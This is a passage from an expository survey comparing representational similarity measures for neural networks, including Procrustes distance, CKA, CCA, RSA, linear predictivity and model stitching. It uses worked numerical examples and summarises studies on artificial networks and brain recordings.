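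The derivation assumed that the layers have the same number of units. If they don't, researchers either add zero units to the narrower layer or reduce the wider one with principal component analysis. Adding zero units doesn't change the nuclear norm, because it only adds zero rows or columns to XᵀY. It is also unnecessary, since the formula works for unequal widths, as Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*. Reducing the wider layer, however, discards some of its variance. Cutting layer B down to two components would discard a quarter of it.

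Comparing convolutional layers also requires deciding whether the rotation can mix positions. If every channel at every position counts as its own unit, it can, and scrambling the positions of one layer's responses doesn't affect the distance. Williams and colleagues instead rotate only the channels and apply the same rotation at each position. They also tried shifting one network's grid relative to the other's, but the best shifts were usually close to zero. The channel-only distance is much faster to compute, and its estimate settled with fewer images. The unrestricted distance was still rising with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

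The estimated Procrustes distance rises as inputs are added because, with few inputs, a rotation in many dimensions can fit accidental correlations and make the layers look closer than they are. Pospisil and colleagues bound this error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their guarantee requires four times as many inputs when the number of units doubles. The worst case they could construct needs only twice as many, so the guarantee may be too cautious. They also offer an estimator with less bias but more variance.

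### How Procrustes distance differs from CKA

Procrustes distance and linear CKA both depend on the singular values of XᵀY. Procrustes uses their sum, the nuclear norm, while the numerator of linear CKA is the sum of their squares, which gives more weight to the largest values. In the four-picture example, the second singular value contributes 2.83 of the 12.93 in the nuclear norm (22%), but 8 of the 110 in CKA's numerator (7%).

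The gap is wider for the two layers in the earlier example, which agree on one component with λ = 100 and each have 50 unrelated components with λ = 1. Their CKA was 0.995, but the cosine of their Procrustes angle is 100/150 = 0.67, the share of variance they have in common. This is a reason to prefer Procrustes when the score should reflect disagreement on many small components.

The two measures have more in common than the division into families suggests. If K and L are the Gram matrices of X and Y, then

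‖XᵀY‖∗ = tr((K^½LK^½)^½),

so we can compute Procrustes distance from tables of inner products without ever finding the rotation. Mathematicians know this distance between tables as the Bures distance. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses the equivalence to show that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalized layers sets upper and lower limits on how far apart the predictions of linear readouts from the two layers are on average. It also follows that Procrustes distance can't tell which units produced the responses, any more than CKA can.

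### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

The best-match procedure only needs a measure that ranks layers, but sorting hundreds of networks into groups requires more. Williams and colleagues want a metric, which is a distance that is zero only for representations that count as equivalent, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. Under the triangle inequality, the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If A and C are both close to B, they must then be close to each other, so a clustering algorithm can safely put all three in one group.

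Many familiar scores fail this test. For example, three layers A, B and C with one unit each could have centered responses that correlate at 0.87 between A and B, 0.87 between B and C, and 0.50 between A and C.

| Measure | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes angle | 30° | 30° | 60° |
| 1 − cosine of that angle | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 1 − linear CKA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The angle just satisfies the triangle inequality. In the other two rows, the distance from A to C is greater than the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. Linear CKA is also a cosine, so its arccosine satisfies the inequality too.

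Procrustes distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality because every rotation has an inverse and rotations preserve distances. If Q is the best rotation of X onto Y, its inverse rotates Y onto X with the same error, so the distance is the same in both directions. For the triangle inequality, combining the best rotation of A onto B with the best rotation of B onto C gives another rotation, which fits A to C with an error no larger than the sum of the two separate errors. The best rotation of A onto C leaves no more error than this one. The argument fails for arbitrary linear maps because they can shrink or enlarge an error.

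Williams and colleagues measured how often the violations occur in recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain during a film clip, and in 2,000 image classifiers from a public catalogue of network designs. With 1 − cos θ as the distance, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions were involved in at least one violation, as were 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of classifiers, compared at their first layer. RSA with Spearman correlation gave violations for 14 of the pairs of brain regions. Clustering the brain regions with 1 − cos θ and with θ produced trees that were about 85% similar.

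These results show that the violations happen and that the choice of distance changes the clusters, but not that the proper metric's clusters describe the brain more accurately. More practically, the proper metric let Williams and colleagues place every network at a point in a space of about 20 dimensions while distorting most distances only slightly. Ordinary regression on those points could predict a brain region's place in the anatomical hierarchy and, moderately well, a classifier's test accuracy.

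### Linear predictivity step by step

Linear predictivity drops the restriction to rotations. If the columns of X are not redundant, the matrix that minimizes ‖Y − XM‖² is the ordinary least-squares solution

M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

Each column of M predicts one target unit as a weighted sum of all the source units. With more source units than inputs, however, XᵀX has no inverse, and a layer can usually fit the given inputs perfectly whatever the target is. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty on large weights. It minimizes ‖Y − XM‖² + λ‖M‖², where λ is now the strength of the penalty, and the solution is

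M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

A small λ leaves the map free to fit noise, and a large one shrinks every prediction towards the mean. The usual way to choose it is cross-validation:

1. Divide the inputs into, say, five groups, and set one aside for testing.
2. Fit the map with each candidate λ on most of the remaining inputs, and measure its error on the rest. Repeat this with different splits and keep the λ with the lowest average error.
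3. Refit the map with that λ on all the inputs outside the test group.
4. Predict the target's responses to the test group and score the predictions.
5. Repeat with each of the other groups as the test group, and average the scores.

The score in step 4 is either R² or a correlation. R² is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared deviation of the target from its mean. It equals 1 for perfect predictions, and on held-out inputs it can be negative if the map does worse than always predicting the mean. Correlation is unaffected by errors of scale. If each prediction's deviation from the mean is half the target's, the correlation is 1 but R² is 0.75.

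Papers differ in how they fit and score linear predictivity. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) fit by ordinary least squares and report a Pearson correlation. When Kornblith and colleagues tested linear regression on CIFAR-10 networks, they computed R² on the same inputs they used for fitting and added the scores from the two directions. We therefore can't infer from its low success rate how well cross-validated ridge regression would have identified the layers.

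### Predicting brain recordings

Neuroscientists began using regression as a similarity measure well before machine learning researchers did. Kornblith and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no one who had used it to compare two artificial networks, while Williams and colleagues cite a 2014 study that used it to compare networks with higher visual cortex. The source is normally a layer of the artificial network, and the target is a set of voxels or recorded neurons. The researcher shows the same images to the network and to a person or animal, fits a separate set of weights for each voxel, and scores the predictions on images not used in the fitting.

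Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would score below 1. To find out how far below, experimenters present the same images more than once. Suppose a voxel's response is a signal that depends only on the image, with variance s, plus independent noise with variance e. Responses to two presentations then correlate at

r = s/(s + e).

A model that predicted the signal exactly would correlate with a single presentation at √r, the noise ceiling. If r is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80, and a model with a correlation of 0.60 reaches 75% of it. The same model explains 0.36 of the variance out of a possible 0.64, or 56%, so the percentage depends on which measure a paper reports. Averaging over four presentations cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the correlation ceiling to 0.94.

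Dividing by the noise ceiling allows comparison between regions with different amounts of noise. But the ceiling is estimated from a few repetitions, and when it is close to zero, small errors in it produce large errors in the corrected score. The correction also assumes a noise-free source, so when one brain predicts another, noise in the source still lowers the score.

### Why prediction has a direction

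In this example, layer X has two units and layer W has one. The four inputs stand for a large sample in which these four patterns are equally common.

| Input | X | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | −1 |

W is a copy of X's first unit, so X predicts W perfectly and R² is 1. In the other direction, W predicts X's first unit perfectly but has no information about the second. Each unit has half the variance of X, so R² is 0.5. Linear CKA gives a single score for the pair, 16/(√32 · 4) = 0.71, and the cosine of the Procrustes angle also happens to be 0.71.

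The regression score is correct in both directions, but one score measures how much of W we can recover from X, and the other measures how much of X we can recover from W. A layer that contains another layer's information and a lot more will predict that layer well, but the other layer won't predict it well in return.

The components from the discussion of CKA make the asymmetry explicit. For least squares on the fitted inputs, with X as source and Y as target,

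R² = Σᵢⱼ μⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)²/Σⱼμⱼ.

The least-squares score weights each match by the target's variance μⱼ alone, whereas linear CKA weights it by both μⱼ and the source's variance λᵢ. Applying any invertible linear map to the source therefore leaves the least-squares score unchanged, but stretching the target changes which parts of it count most. Ridge regression is more sensitive to the source's scaling because its penalty discourages the large coefficients needed to use directions in which the source varies little.

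### Canonical correlation analysis

Dropping the target's weights as well gives a symmetric measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has used every dimension of the narrower layer. The similarity score is the average of the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, or of their squares.

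Another way to compute CCA is to whiten both layers first. Whitening replaces X with X(XᵀX)^(−½), whose columns are uncorrelated and of equal length. This removes all information about which directions were large or small. Williams and colleagues show that CCA is then the Procrustes problem on the whitened layers, and the canonical correlations are the singular values in its solution. They also describe partial whitening, which gives a range of measures between Procrustes and CCA.

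Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the CCA score. For X and W in the last example, the score is 1 because the only dimension of W is fully present in X. In the transformer test by Kornblith and colleagues, rescaling each unit raised the accuracy of linear CKA from 78.6% to 95.6% but left CCA's accuracy at 87.8%, because CCA scores don't depend on the scale of each unit.

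Kornblith and colleagues prove that once layers have at least as many units as there are inputs, and their rows are linearly independent, any measure invariant to invertible linear maps gives all of them the same score. This is because an invertible map can turn any such layer into any other. With 1,000 images, for example, CCA can't distinguish a layer of 4,096 units in a trained network from one in an untrained network. When there are fewer units than inputs, CCA still counts a direction with very little variance, which may be noise, as much as a dominant one.

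Two variants try to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the smallest principal components, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on the rest. Stretching a layer can change which components are kept, so SVCCA is unaffected by an invertible linear map only if the kept components still span the same space. Kornblith and colleagues tried several cut-offs on their CIFAR-10 networks, but none revealed the correspondence between layers.

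Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ/Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|.

Here hᵢ contains the inputs' values on the i-th canonical direction of X, and xⱼ is the column of unit j's responses. A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the units' activity. The weights come from only one of the layers, so PWCCA is not symmetric, and it is not invariant to all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products and the correlations in this formula turns it into the R² for predicting X from Y, so PWCCA is in effect closer to linear regression than to CCA.

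### Judging a map by what the network can do with it

All these scores measure error in the activations and treat an error of a given size as equally bad in every direction (or, in CCA, every whitened direction), but a network's later layers may be far more sensitive to some errors than to others. Model stitching accounts for this. The experimenter runs an input through the first network up to some layer, applies a fitted map to the activations, and feeds the result into the second network at the corresponding layer. The score is how well the combined network performs the task.

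Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together pairs of convolutional networks that had the same design but different random starts. They fitted the map from one network's activations to the other's either by least squares, as in linear predictivity, or by training it on the task with both networks frozen. In ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, the maps trained on the task almost fully preserved the second network's accuracy at most layers, and even the worst kept 80% of it. Least-squares maps did well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

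They then trained the map on the task, starting from the least-squares solution, and tracked the similarity scores. The combined network's predictions improved, but R² fell. R² could not rise, because the least-squares solution already has the highest R² possible, but the improved predictions show that the map with the smallest error in the activations was not the most useful one. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower the CKA between its input and output without losing accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 while accuracy barely changed. For comparison, the average CKA between stitched activations and the second network's own was 0.92 for ResNets.

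One network may therefore be able to use another's representation even when their similarity score is low. A successful stitch also doesn't mean that the two representations are nearly the same, because the map may discard information the second network doesn't use. Csiszárik and colleagues found that maps restricted to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions also performed better when trained on the task than when fitted by least squares, so the directions with the most variance were not always the most important for classification.

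## What each measure ignores, and how often they disagree

Two measures can disagree about a pair of layers because one ignores a difference that the other counts. For each measure, the table lists the changes to a layer that leave the score the same. Here, RSA correlates the two lists of dissimilarities, and linear predictivity uses least squares with an intercept and a single R² computed over all the target layer's units.

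| Measure | Permutation | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Constant offset | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA, cosine distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RSA, correlation distance | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RBF CKA | Yes | Yes | If σ scales with the layer | Yes | No |
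| Procrustes angle, centered layers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canonical correlation (CCA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear predictivity, change to the source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear predictivity, change to the target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three versions of RSA differ only in their inner function. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two responses, and an offset changes that angle because it moves both responses relative to the origin. Correlation distance is also sensitive to offsets and, as shown earlier, to rotation. Centering each unit first removes the offset for all three versions.

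The last row depends on how the score combines the target's units. Many papers average a correlation over units, and that average can change when the target rotates. In the earlier example where W copies X's first unit, W predicts that unit with a correlation of 1 and carries no information about the second, so the average is 0.50. If we rotate X by 45°, each new unit is an equal mixture of the old two and W correlates with each at 0.71, so the average rises to 0.71. The pooled R² is 0.5 before and after the rotation.

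Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores both rotation and the scale of each individual unit must ignore every invertible linear map. This is because the singular value decomposition writes any invertible matrix as a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation. So standardizing every unit before computing CKA makes the score independent of the units' scales, but also makes it depend on how the layer was rotated beforehand.

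### Why wide layers become indistinguishable

CCA ignores the most, which is why it can't tell wide layers apart, as noted earlier. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for any measure s that ignores every invertible linear map. Let X and Y be any two layers with n inputs and p units each, and suppose the n rows of each matrix are linearly independent, which requires p to be at least n. Then X and Y get the same score with every third layer Z. The proof has four steps:

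1. The rows of X are n independent vectors in a space of p dimensions. Add p − n more rows to complete them to a basis, which gives a square, invertible matrix X′.
2. Do the same for Y to get Y′.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible because it is a product of invertible matrices, and X′A = Y′.
4. The top n rows of that equation are XA = Y. Since s ignores A, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

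For example, suppose one layer responds to two inputs with (3, 4) and (4, 3), which are nearly parallel, and another responds with (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The matrix A with rows (−3/7, 4/7) and (4/7, −3/7) turns the first pair into the second, so no measure of this kind can distinguish the layers.

Centering lowers the threshold by one. The rows of a centered matrix sum to zero, so the last row is minus the sum of the others. If the first n − 1 rows are independent, the proof gives a matrix A that maps them to the corresponding rows of Y, and A then also maps the last row to the last row of Y. This is why layer B in the four-picture example, with three units and four inputs, matched layer A perfectly.

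In a score grid, every target layer above the threshold gets the same score, so the best match among them is arbitrary. More inputs would help, but a layer of 290,400 units would need over 290,000 of them. Some convolutional layers have more units than the network had training examples, and Kornblith and colleagues find it odd that a measure could need more inputs than the training set contains. The theorem also applies to least-squares regression when the wide layer is the source. It doesn't apply to ridge regression, because the ridge penalty makes the score depend on the source's scale.

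### Tripling one axis

A small example shows how much the measures can disagree. One layer has two units, and its responses to four inputs are the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A second layer gives the same responses, except that the first unit's values are tripled, so the square becomes a rectangle.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear predictivity, R², either direction | 1.00 |
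| CCA | 1.00 |
| Cosine of the Procrustes angle | 0.89 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson | 0.56 |

Linear predictivity is perfect in both directions because the fitted map can multiply the first unit by 3 in one direction and by 1/3 in the other. CCA whitens both layers, which turns the rectangle back into a square.

A rotation can't stretch anything, and the axes already line up, so the best rotation leaves the layer unchanged. The standard deviations of the two units are equal in the first layer and in the ratio 3 to 1 in the second. The Procrustes score is the cosine between (1, 1) and (3, 1), which is 4/√20 = 0.89. CKA uses variances, so it is the cosine between (1, 1) and (9, 1), which is 10/√164 = 0.78.

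RSA compares the six distances between the corners. The square has four sides of length 2 and two diagonals of length 2.83. The rectangle has two sides of length 2, two of length 6 and two diagonals of length 6.32. Pearson correlation is low because two of the sides are now almost as long as the diagonals. Spearman correlation is higher because the diagonals are still the longest distances, and no pair of distances has changed order. It falls below 1 only because the four sides were equal and now have two different lengths.

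If we multiply the first unit by 100 instead of 3, the Procrustes cosine and CKA both fall to 0.71 and the Pearson version of RSA falls to 0.50, while the other scores stay the same. So a score of 0.8 on one measure has no fixed equivalent on another.

The best match can also depend on the measure. Suppose the candidates for matching the square are the rectangle and a copy of the square with a third unit added. The third unit responds with 0.9 to the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and with −0.9 to the other two.

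| Target | Linear predictivity from the square | Procrustes cosine | Linear CKA | RSA, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | **1.00** | **0.89** | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Square with a third unit | 0.71 | 0.84 | **0.87** | **1.00** |

Linear predictivity and Procrustes pick the rectangle as the closer match, while CKA and RSA pick the layer with the third unit. CCA gives both a score of 1. The third unit is uncorrelated with the first two, so it can't be predicted from the square, but it lengthens all four sides equally and doesn't change the diagonals. Any two lists of distances with equal sides and equal, longer diagonals have a Pearson correlation of 1.

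### Finding the corresponding layer

The measures also disagreed in Kornblith and colleagues' test, described earlier, on convolutional networks with different random starts. Linear CKA almost always found the corresponding layer, while linear regression and CCA did much worse. The worst CCA variant succeeded 1.4% of the time, well below the 11% expected from guessing randomly among the nine layers, so its errors were systematic. Part of the reason may be that the layers differed in width, and a wider target gives CCA more directions to match.

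Their transformers, whose layers all had the same width, gave a different ranking. The comparison covered all 45 pairs of ten networks and used responses to 75,804 tokens, recorded at four points within each of the 12 sublayers. The table shows the percentage of sublayers identified correctly.

| Measure | After normalization | After rescaling each unit | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual connection |
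|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 of the median | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

CCA was more accurate than linear CKA at three of the four points, but it missed a pattern that CKA detected. Transformers alternate attention sublayers, which mix information between tokens, with feed-forward sublayers, which process each token separately. After the rescaling step, CKA showed that sublayers of the same type resembled each other more than they resembled sublayers of the other type. CCA can't detect this pattern because its scores don't change when units are rescaled.

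These results are from small networks in 2019. They are still strong evidence that linear CKA can match corresponding layers well, but the transformer results count against treating it as the best measure for every architecture. The test also measures only how well layers can be told apart, not whether a drop in the score means that a network has started to compute something different.

### Comparing scores with what the network does

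Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, describe two studies that check this. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) altered representations in ways that separate evidence showed to affect the network's computation, and only some measures detected the change. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* cites the same study among those in which Procrustes distance sometimes did better than linear CKA.

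CKA could miss such a change if, for example, a layer had one component with λ = 100 and 50 components with λ = 1, and someone deleted the 50 small ones. The CKA between the original and the damaged layer would be 0.998, and the Procrustes cosine would be 0.82. If the task depended on the small components, the deletion could ruin the network's accuracy despite the high CKA.

The opposite failure also occurs. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, Davari and colleagues (2023) showed that CKA can be changed to arbitrary values without materially changing what the network computes. Csiszárik and colleagues had already lowered CKA below 0.7 in their stitching experiment with almost no loss of accuracy.

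In the square example, adding a third unit that responds with 10 to two opposite corners and −10 to the other two leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer gives that unit a weight of zero. But CKA with the original layer falls to 0.01, and the Procrustes cosine falls to 0.14. CCA and linear predictivity from the altered layer to the original both stay at 1, because a fitted map can also give the extra unit a weight of zero. Any measure that gives weight to large activations, including CKA and Procrustes, will count them whether or not the network uses them.

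Despite both failures, CKA can be related to function in ordinary trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network to make it eight times as deep, which lowered its accuracy. By CKA, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, the classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which agrees with the CKA scores.

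### Telling families of models apart

Another way to test a measure is to check whether it gives higher scores to pairs of models of the same kind. Wu and colleagues tried this in 2025 on 35 vision models in six families. Four of the families were convolutional networks and standard vision transformers, each trained with or without labels. The other two, ConvNeXt and Swin, combine features of both designs. They ran every model on 50 images from each ImageNet class and compared the models' penultimate layers.

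Their main statistic, d′, is the average score within families minus the average score between families, divided by a pooled standard deviation. They also computed a silhouette score, which is near 1 when each model is much closer to its own family than to the other, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair from the same family scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from different families, so 0.5 means no separation.

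| Measure | d′ | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that stricter measures separate families better. Among the three measures that fit a map, d′ supports this, falling steadily from soft matching, the strictest, to linear predictivity, the loosest. However, soft matching and Procrustes have nearly the same AUC. Strictness also doesn't explain why RSA has a clearly higher d′ than Procrustes, since Wu and colleagues describe both as ignoring the same rotations.

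Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test relies on an intuition that model families should separate. If a transformer and a convolutional network have learned the same thing, a measure that separates them may be responding to details of the architecture. Linear predictivity's low score could then mean that models in different families contain much the same information in different proportions. The study didn't include CKA and compared only one layer per model, so it offers little guidance on which measure to use for matching layers.

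### Ranking 27 representations

Khaous and Wisniewski used the acoustics of vowels as a standard that doesn't depend on any of the networks being compared. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel at a point in a plane, and standard signal processing can measure them from a recording. In October 2026 they reported how closely 27 speech representations reproduce this arrangement in 15 languages, using RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes to measure the similarity.

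Twelve of the representations came from trained audio models, and four were acoustic features that involve no learning. The other eleven were controls, namely nine untrained networks and an image model applied in two ways to pictures of the sound. The table gives the rank correlation between the orderings that two measures produced.

| Pair of measures | All 27 | 16 without controls | The same 16, English only |
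|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.635 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.785 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first column is largely due to the controls. The median RSA score was 0.50 for untrained networks and 0.90 for pre-trained speech and audio models, so any reasonable measure ranks them correctly. Without the controls, the representations are closer together and the measures agree less. The size of the drop is uncertain because, with only 16 items, the 95% interval for the agreement between RSA and CKA runs from 0.62 to 0.96.

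The measures agreed better on the coarser question of whether pre-trained models score higher than acoustic features. All three scored the pre-trained models higher, by 7% to 9% of the distance from an untrained network's score to a perfect score.

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of measure. They drew random sets of five English vowel categories and computed the gap in RSA score between a trained model and a set of acoustic features. The gap averaged about 0.055, but differed by an average of 0.146 between draws. Increasing the number of categories from 5 to 28 left the average gap almost unchanged.

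The effect on rankings depended on the number of categories. For the 16 representations without controls, rankings from two draws of five categories correlated at only 0.313. With 14 categories the correlation was 0.838, above the 0.635 between RSA and Procrustes on English. Khaous and Wisniewski's claim therefore holds for rankings only when there are few categories. With more, the choice of measure affects the order more than the choice of categories does, though the categories still have more influence on the size of the gap.

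Conclusions can also depend on choices within a single measure. In a test of whether RSA and CKA scores change differently with the number of categories, switching RSA from Euclidean to cosine distance changed the answer in four of five configurations. All these comparisons were between a network and a two-dimensional reference. Two layers of large networks differ along many more dimensions, so there are more ways for the measures to disagree.

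### Duplicated units and comparisons with the brain

Yamins and Nayebi cite a similar comparison for models of the brain, in which Soni and colleagues (2024) scored a collection of networks with three measures. Across the networks, ridge regression scores correlated at 0.73 with RSA and 0.67 with CKA, while RSA and CKA correlated at 0.64. Each measure therefore accounts for at most about half of the variation in another.

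Yamins and Nayebi's explanation is that networks can contain different numbers of copies of the same unit. Regression can spread its weights over the copies, so they don't affect its result. RSA and CKA add up the contributions of all units, so they count every copy.

The square example shows this. A layer with nine copies of the square's first unit and one copy of its second has the same Gram matrix and distances as the rectangle, where the first unit is multiplied by three, because 3² = 9. All the rectangle's scores in the table therefore apply to this layer, including 0.78 for CKA and 1.00 for linear predictivity, even though each of its units is an exact copy of a unit in the square.

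A brain recording can produce the same effect without any difference in the brain. If electrodes pick up many neurons of one type, that type counts more in RSA and CKA. Yamins and Nayebi can't say which explanation accounts for the published disagreements. They show mathematically that a table of similarities splits into a core, which reflects what the task requires, and a remainder due to copies and rescaling. The remainder can dominate the comparison. They suggest several ways to remove it but have not yet tested whether this makes the measures agree on existing benchmarks.

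### What follows from a high score

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that the readout interpretation of CKA, described earlier, extends to CCA. A high score on either measure means that linear readouts trained on the same random targets tend to agree. For CCA, the penalty is on the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, so the readout can put large weights on directions with little variance. The readout interpretation makes invariance to rotations and shifts less arbitrary, because neither affects the accuracy of a readout that has an intercept and a penalty on its squared weights.

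The paper's bounds on how far readouts can differ, mentioned earlier, also imply that Procrustes distance is the stricter criterion. If the distance between two suitably normalized layers is small, their readouts must be close on average. Close readouts guarantee a small distance only if the layers' Gram matrices differ along few directions. When small differences are spread over many directions, the distance can be large even though the readouts are close.

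An average over random targets gives little information about any particular target. In the earlier example, two layers share a component with λ = 100, each has 50 unrelated components with λ = 1, and their CKA is 0.995. If a target follows one of the first layer's small components, a readout trained without a penalty can predict it perfectly from that layer but not at all from the second. A researcher interested in a specific property, such as whether a statement is true, should therefore train a readout for that property on each layer rather than rely on CKA.

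In May 2026 Bertram and colleagues argued that complete agreement in decoding does not determine how the units encode the inputs. In their digit networks, RSA and CKA stayed the same while the organization of the units changed. When they made the added training term five times as strong as in their main comparison, RSA with the original network was still 0.897 and CKA 0.936, but their measure of how the units are organized had fallen from 1 to 0.284.

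They then compared small groups of neurons with the whole recorded population, using recordings of 1,139 neurons from the mouse retina and 630 from its primary visual cortex. With the best selection method, 5% of the neurons or fewer brought most scores near their maximum. For RSA and CKA, a random selection was enough. Groups drawn from a few clusters of similar neurons also scored nearly as high as groups spread over the whole population. A high score therefore can't show that a model has counterparts for every type of neuron in a brain region.

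Bertram and colleagues accept that RSA and CKA were never meant to show that two networks use the same circuits. They also acknowledge that their digit networks were shallow, and that the added training term changed both how selective the units were and how they clustered, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Nobody has yet checked their alternative measure against known differences in circuits between a model and a brain.

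### Is any measure best?

Kornblith and colleagues call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture. They nevertheless concluded in 2019 that CKA was much better than earlier methods at finding corresponding layers. Wu and colleagues advise researchers to choose a measure based on what they want to distinguish, while Khaous and Wisniewski would rather see more tests against external standards than a better measure.

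Yamins and Nayebi call the search for the right measure "a bit moot". In their theory, a hard task constrains networks so tightly that any two that match under a linear map must also match unit by unit. But the theory assumes that networks have no redundant units, and Yamins and Nayebi themselves attribute the disagreement between RSA and CKA in practice to duplicated units. Until someone measures how redundant real networks are, the theory is a weak reason to treat the choice of measure as unimportant.

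The theory predicts that, among networks that perform a hard task well, ridge regression should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA does, because it ignores copies that make no difference to the task. Bo and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. Yamins and Nayebi reply that many of the networks in that study had random filters and performed poorly, so the theory doesn't apply to them. They haven't yet tested the prediction on well-trained networks alone. There is also some evidence against using regression as a general standard. Bertram and colleagues cite model-recovery experiments by Avitan and Golan (2025) in which the model that scored highest by linear readout was often not the one that had generated the data.

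There is a stronger case for choosing the measure to suit the question. Someone who wants to reuse a linear detector on another network can fit a linear map between the layers, even if units are stretched or duplicated, so linear predictivity is the relevant score. A study of whether two networks give the same features the same prominence needs to detect stretching, so CKA or Procrustes is more suitable. None of these measures is strict enough for claims about individual neurons, which require a measure that matches units.

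Using two measures can also show how two layers differ. If linear predictivity is high in both directions but CKA is low, as with the rectangle, the layers contain the same information in different proportions. If CKA is high but linear predictivity is low in one direction, the target probably has many small components that the source lacks.

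## Why the two directions differ and no single network score results

With the same measure, matching A's layers to B can still give different results from matching B's layers to A. This can happen because the measure is asymmetric, meaning that the score of X with Y differs from the score of Y with X. It can also happen with a symmetric measure, because the best entry in a row is not always the best entry in its column.

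### Measures with a direction

Linear predictivity is the main directional measure. In the earlier example, X predicted W better than W predicted X. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) looked for the same asymmetry between artificial vision networks and neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Networks that explained about half of variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict.

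One possible cause of the difference between the two directions is that electrodes reach only a few of the brain's neurons. Muzellec and Kar point out that predictions between two monkeys are symmetric, and conclude that the mismatch with the networks is real. This comparison alone isn't conclusive, because two recordings of similar size could predict each other equally well even if both missed most of the neurons. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, leave the effect of recording only some neurons to future work.

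Another possible cause is how a network spreads its variance across principal components. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained image networks with a penalty that controlled how steeply variance falls from one component to the next. In the networks with the steepest fall, neurons explained 29% of the units' variance, up from 12% without the penalty. The study used a single layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the increase.

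Kostousov and colleagues combine the two directions with a harmonic mean, 2fr/(f + r), where f is the variance the network explains in the neurons and r is the variance the neurons explain in the network. This mean stays close to the lower value when the two are far apart. It rose from about 20% to 31%. They call the accompanying loss in f modest, but the formula implies that f fell from above 40% to about a third, so the two directions became more symmetric partly because f dropped.

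The direction can also change which network looks most like the brain. Thobani and colleagues compared brain scans of people viewing photographs with several vision networks. Some were topographic, meaning that they were trained with the usual objective plus a constraint on how units are arranged in space. Ridge regression from the networks to the brain gave them all similar scores. Regression from the brain to the networks gave very different scores, with the highest for topographic networks with a moderate spatial constraint. They recommend fitting in both directions and averaging the scores, as one would when comparing two brains.

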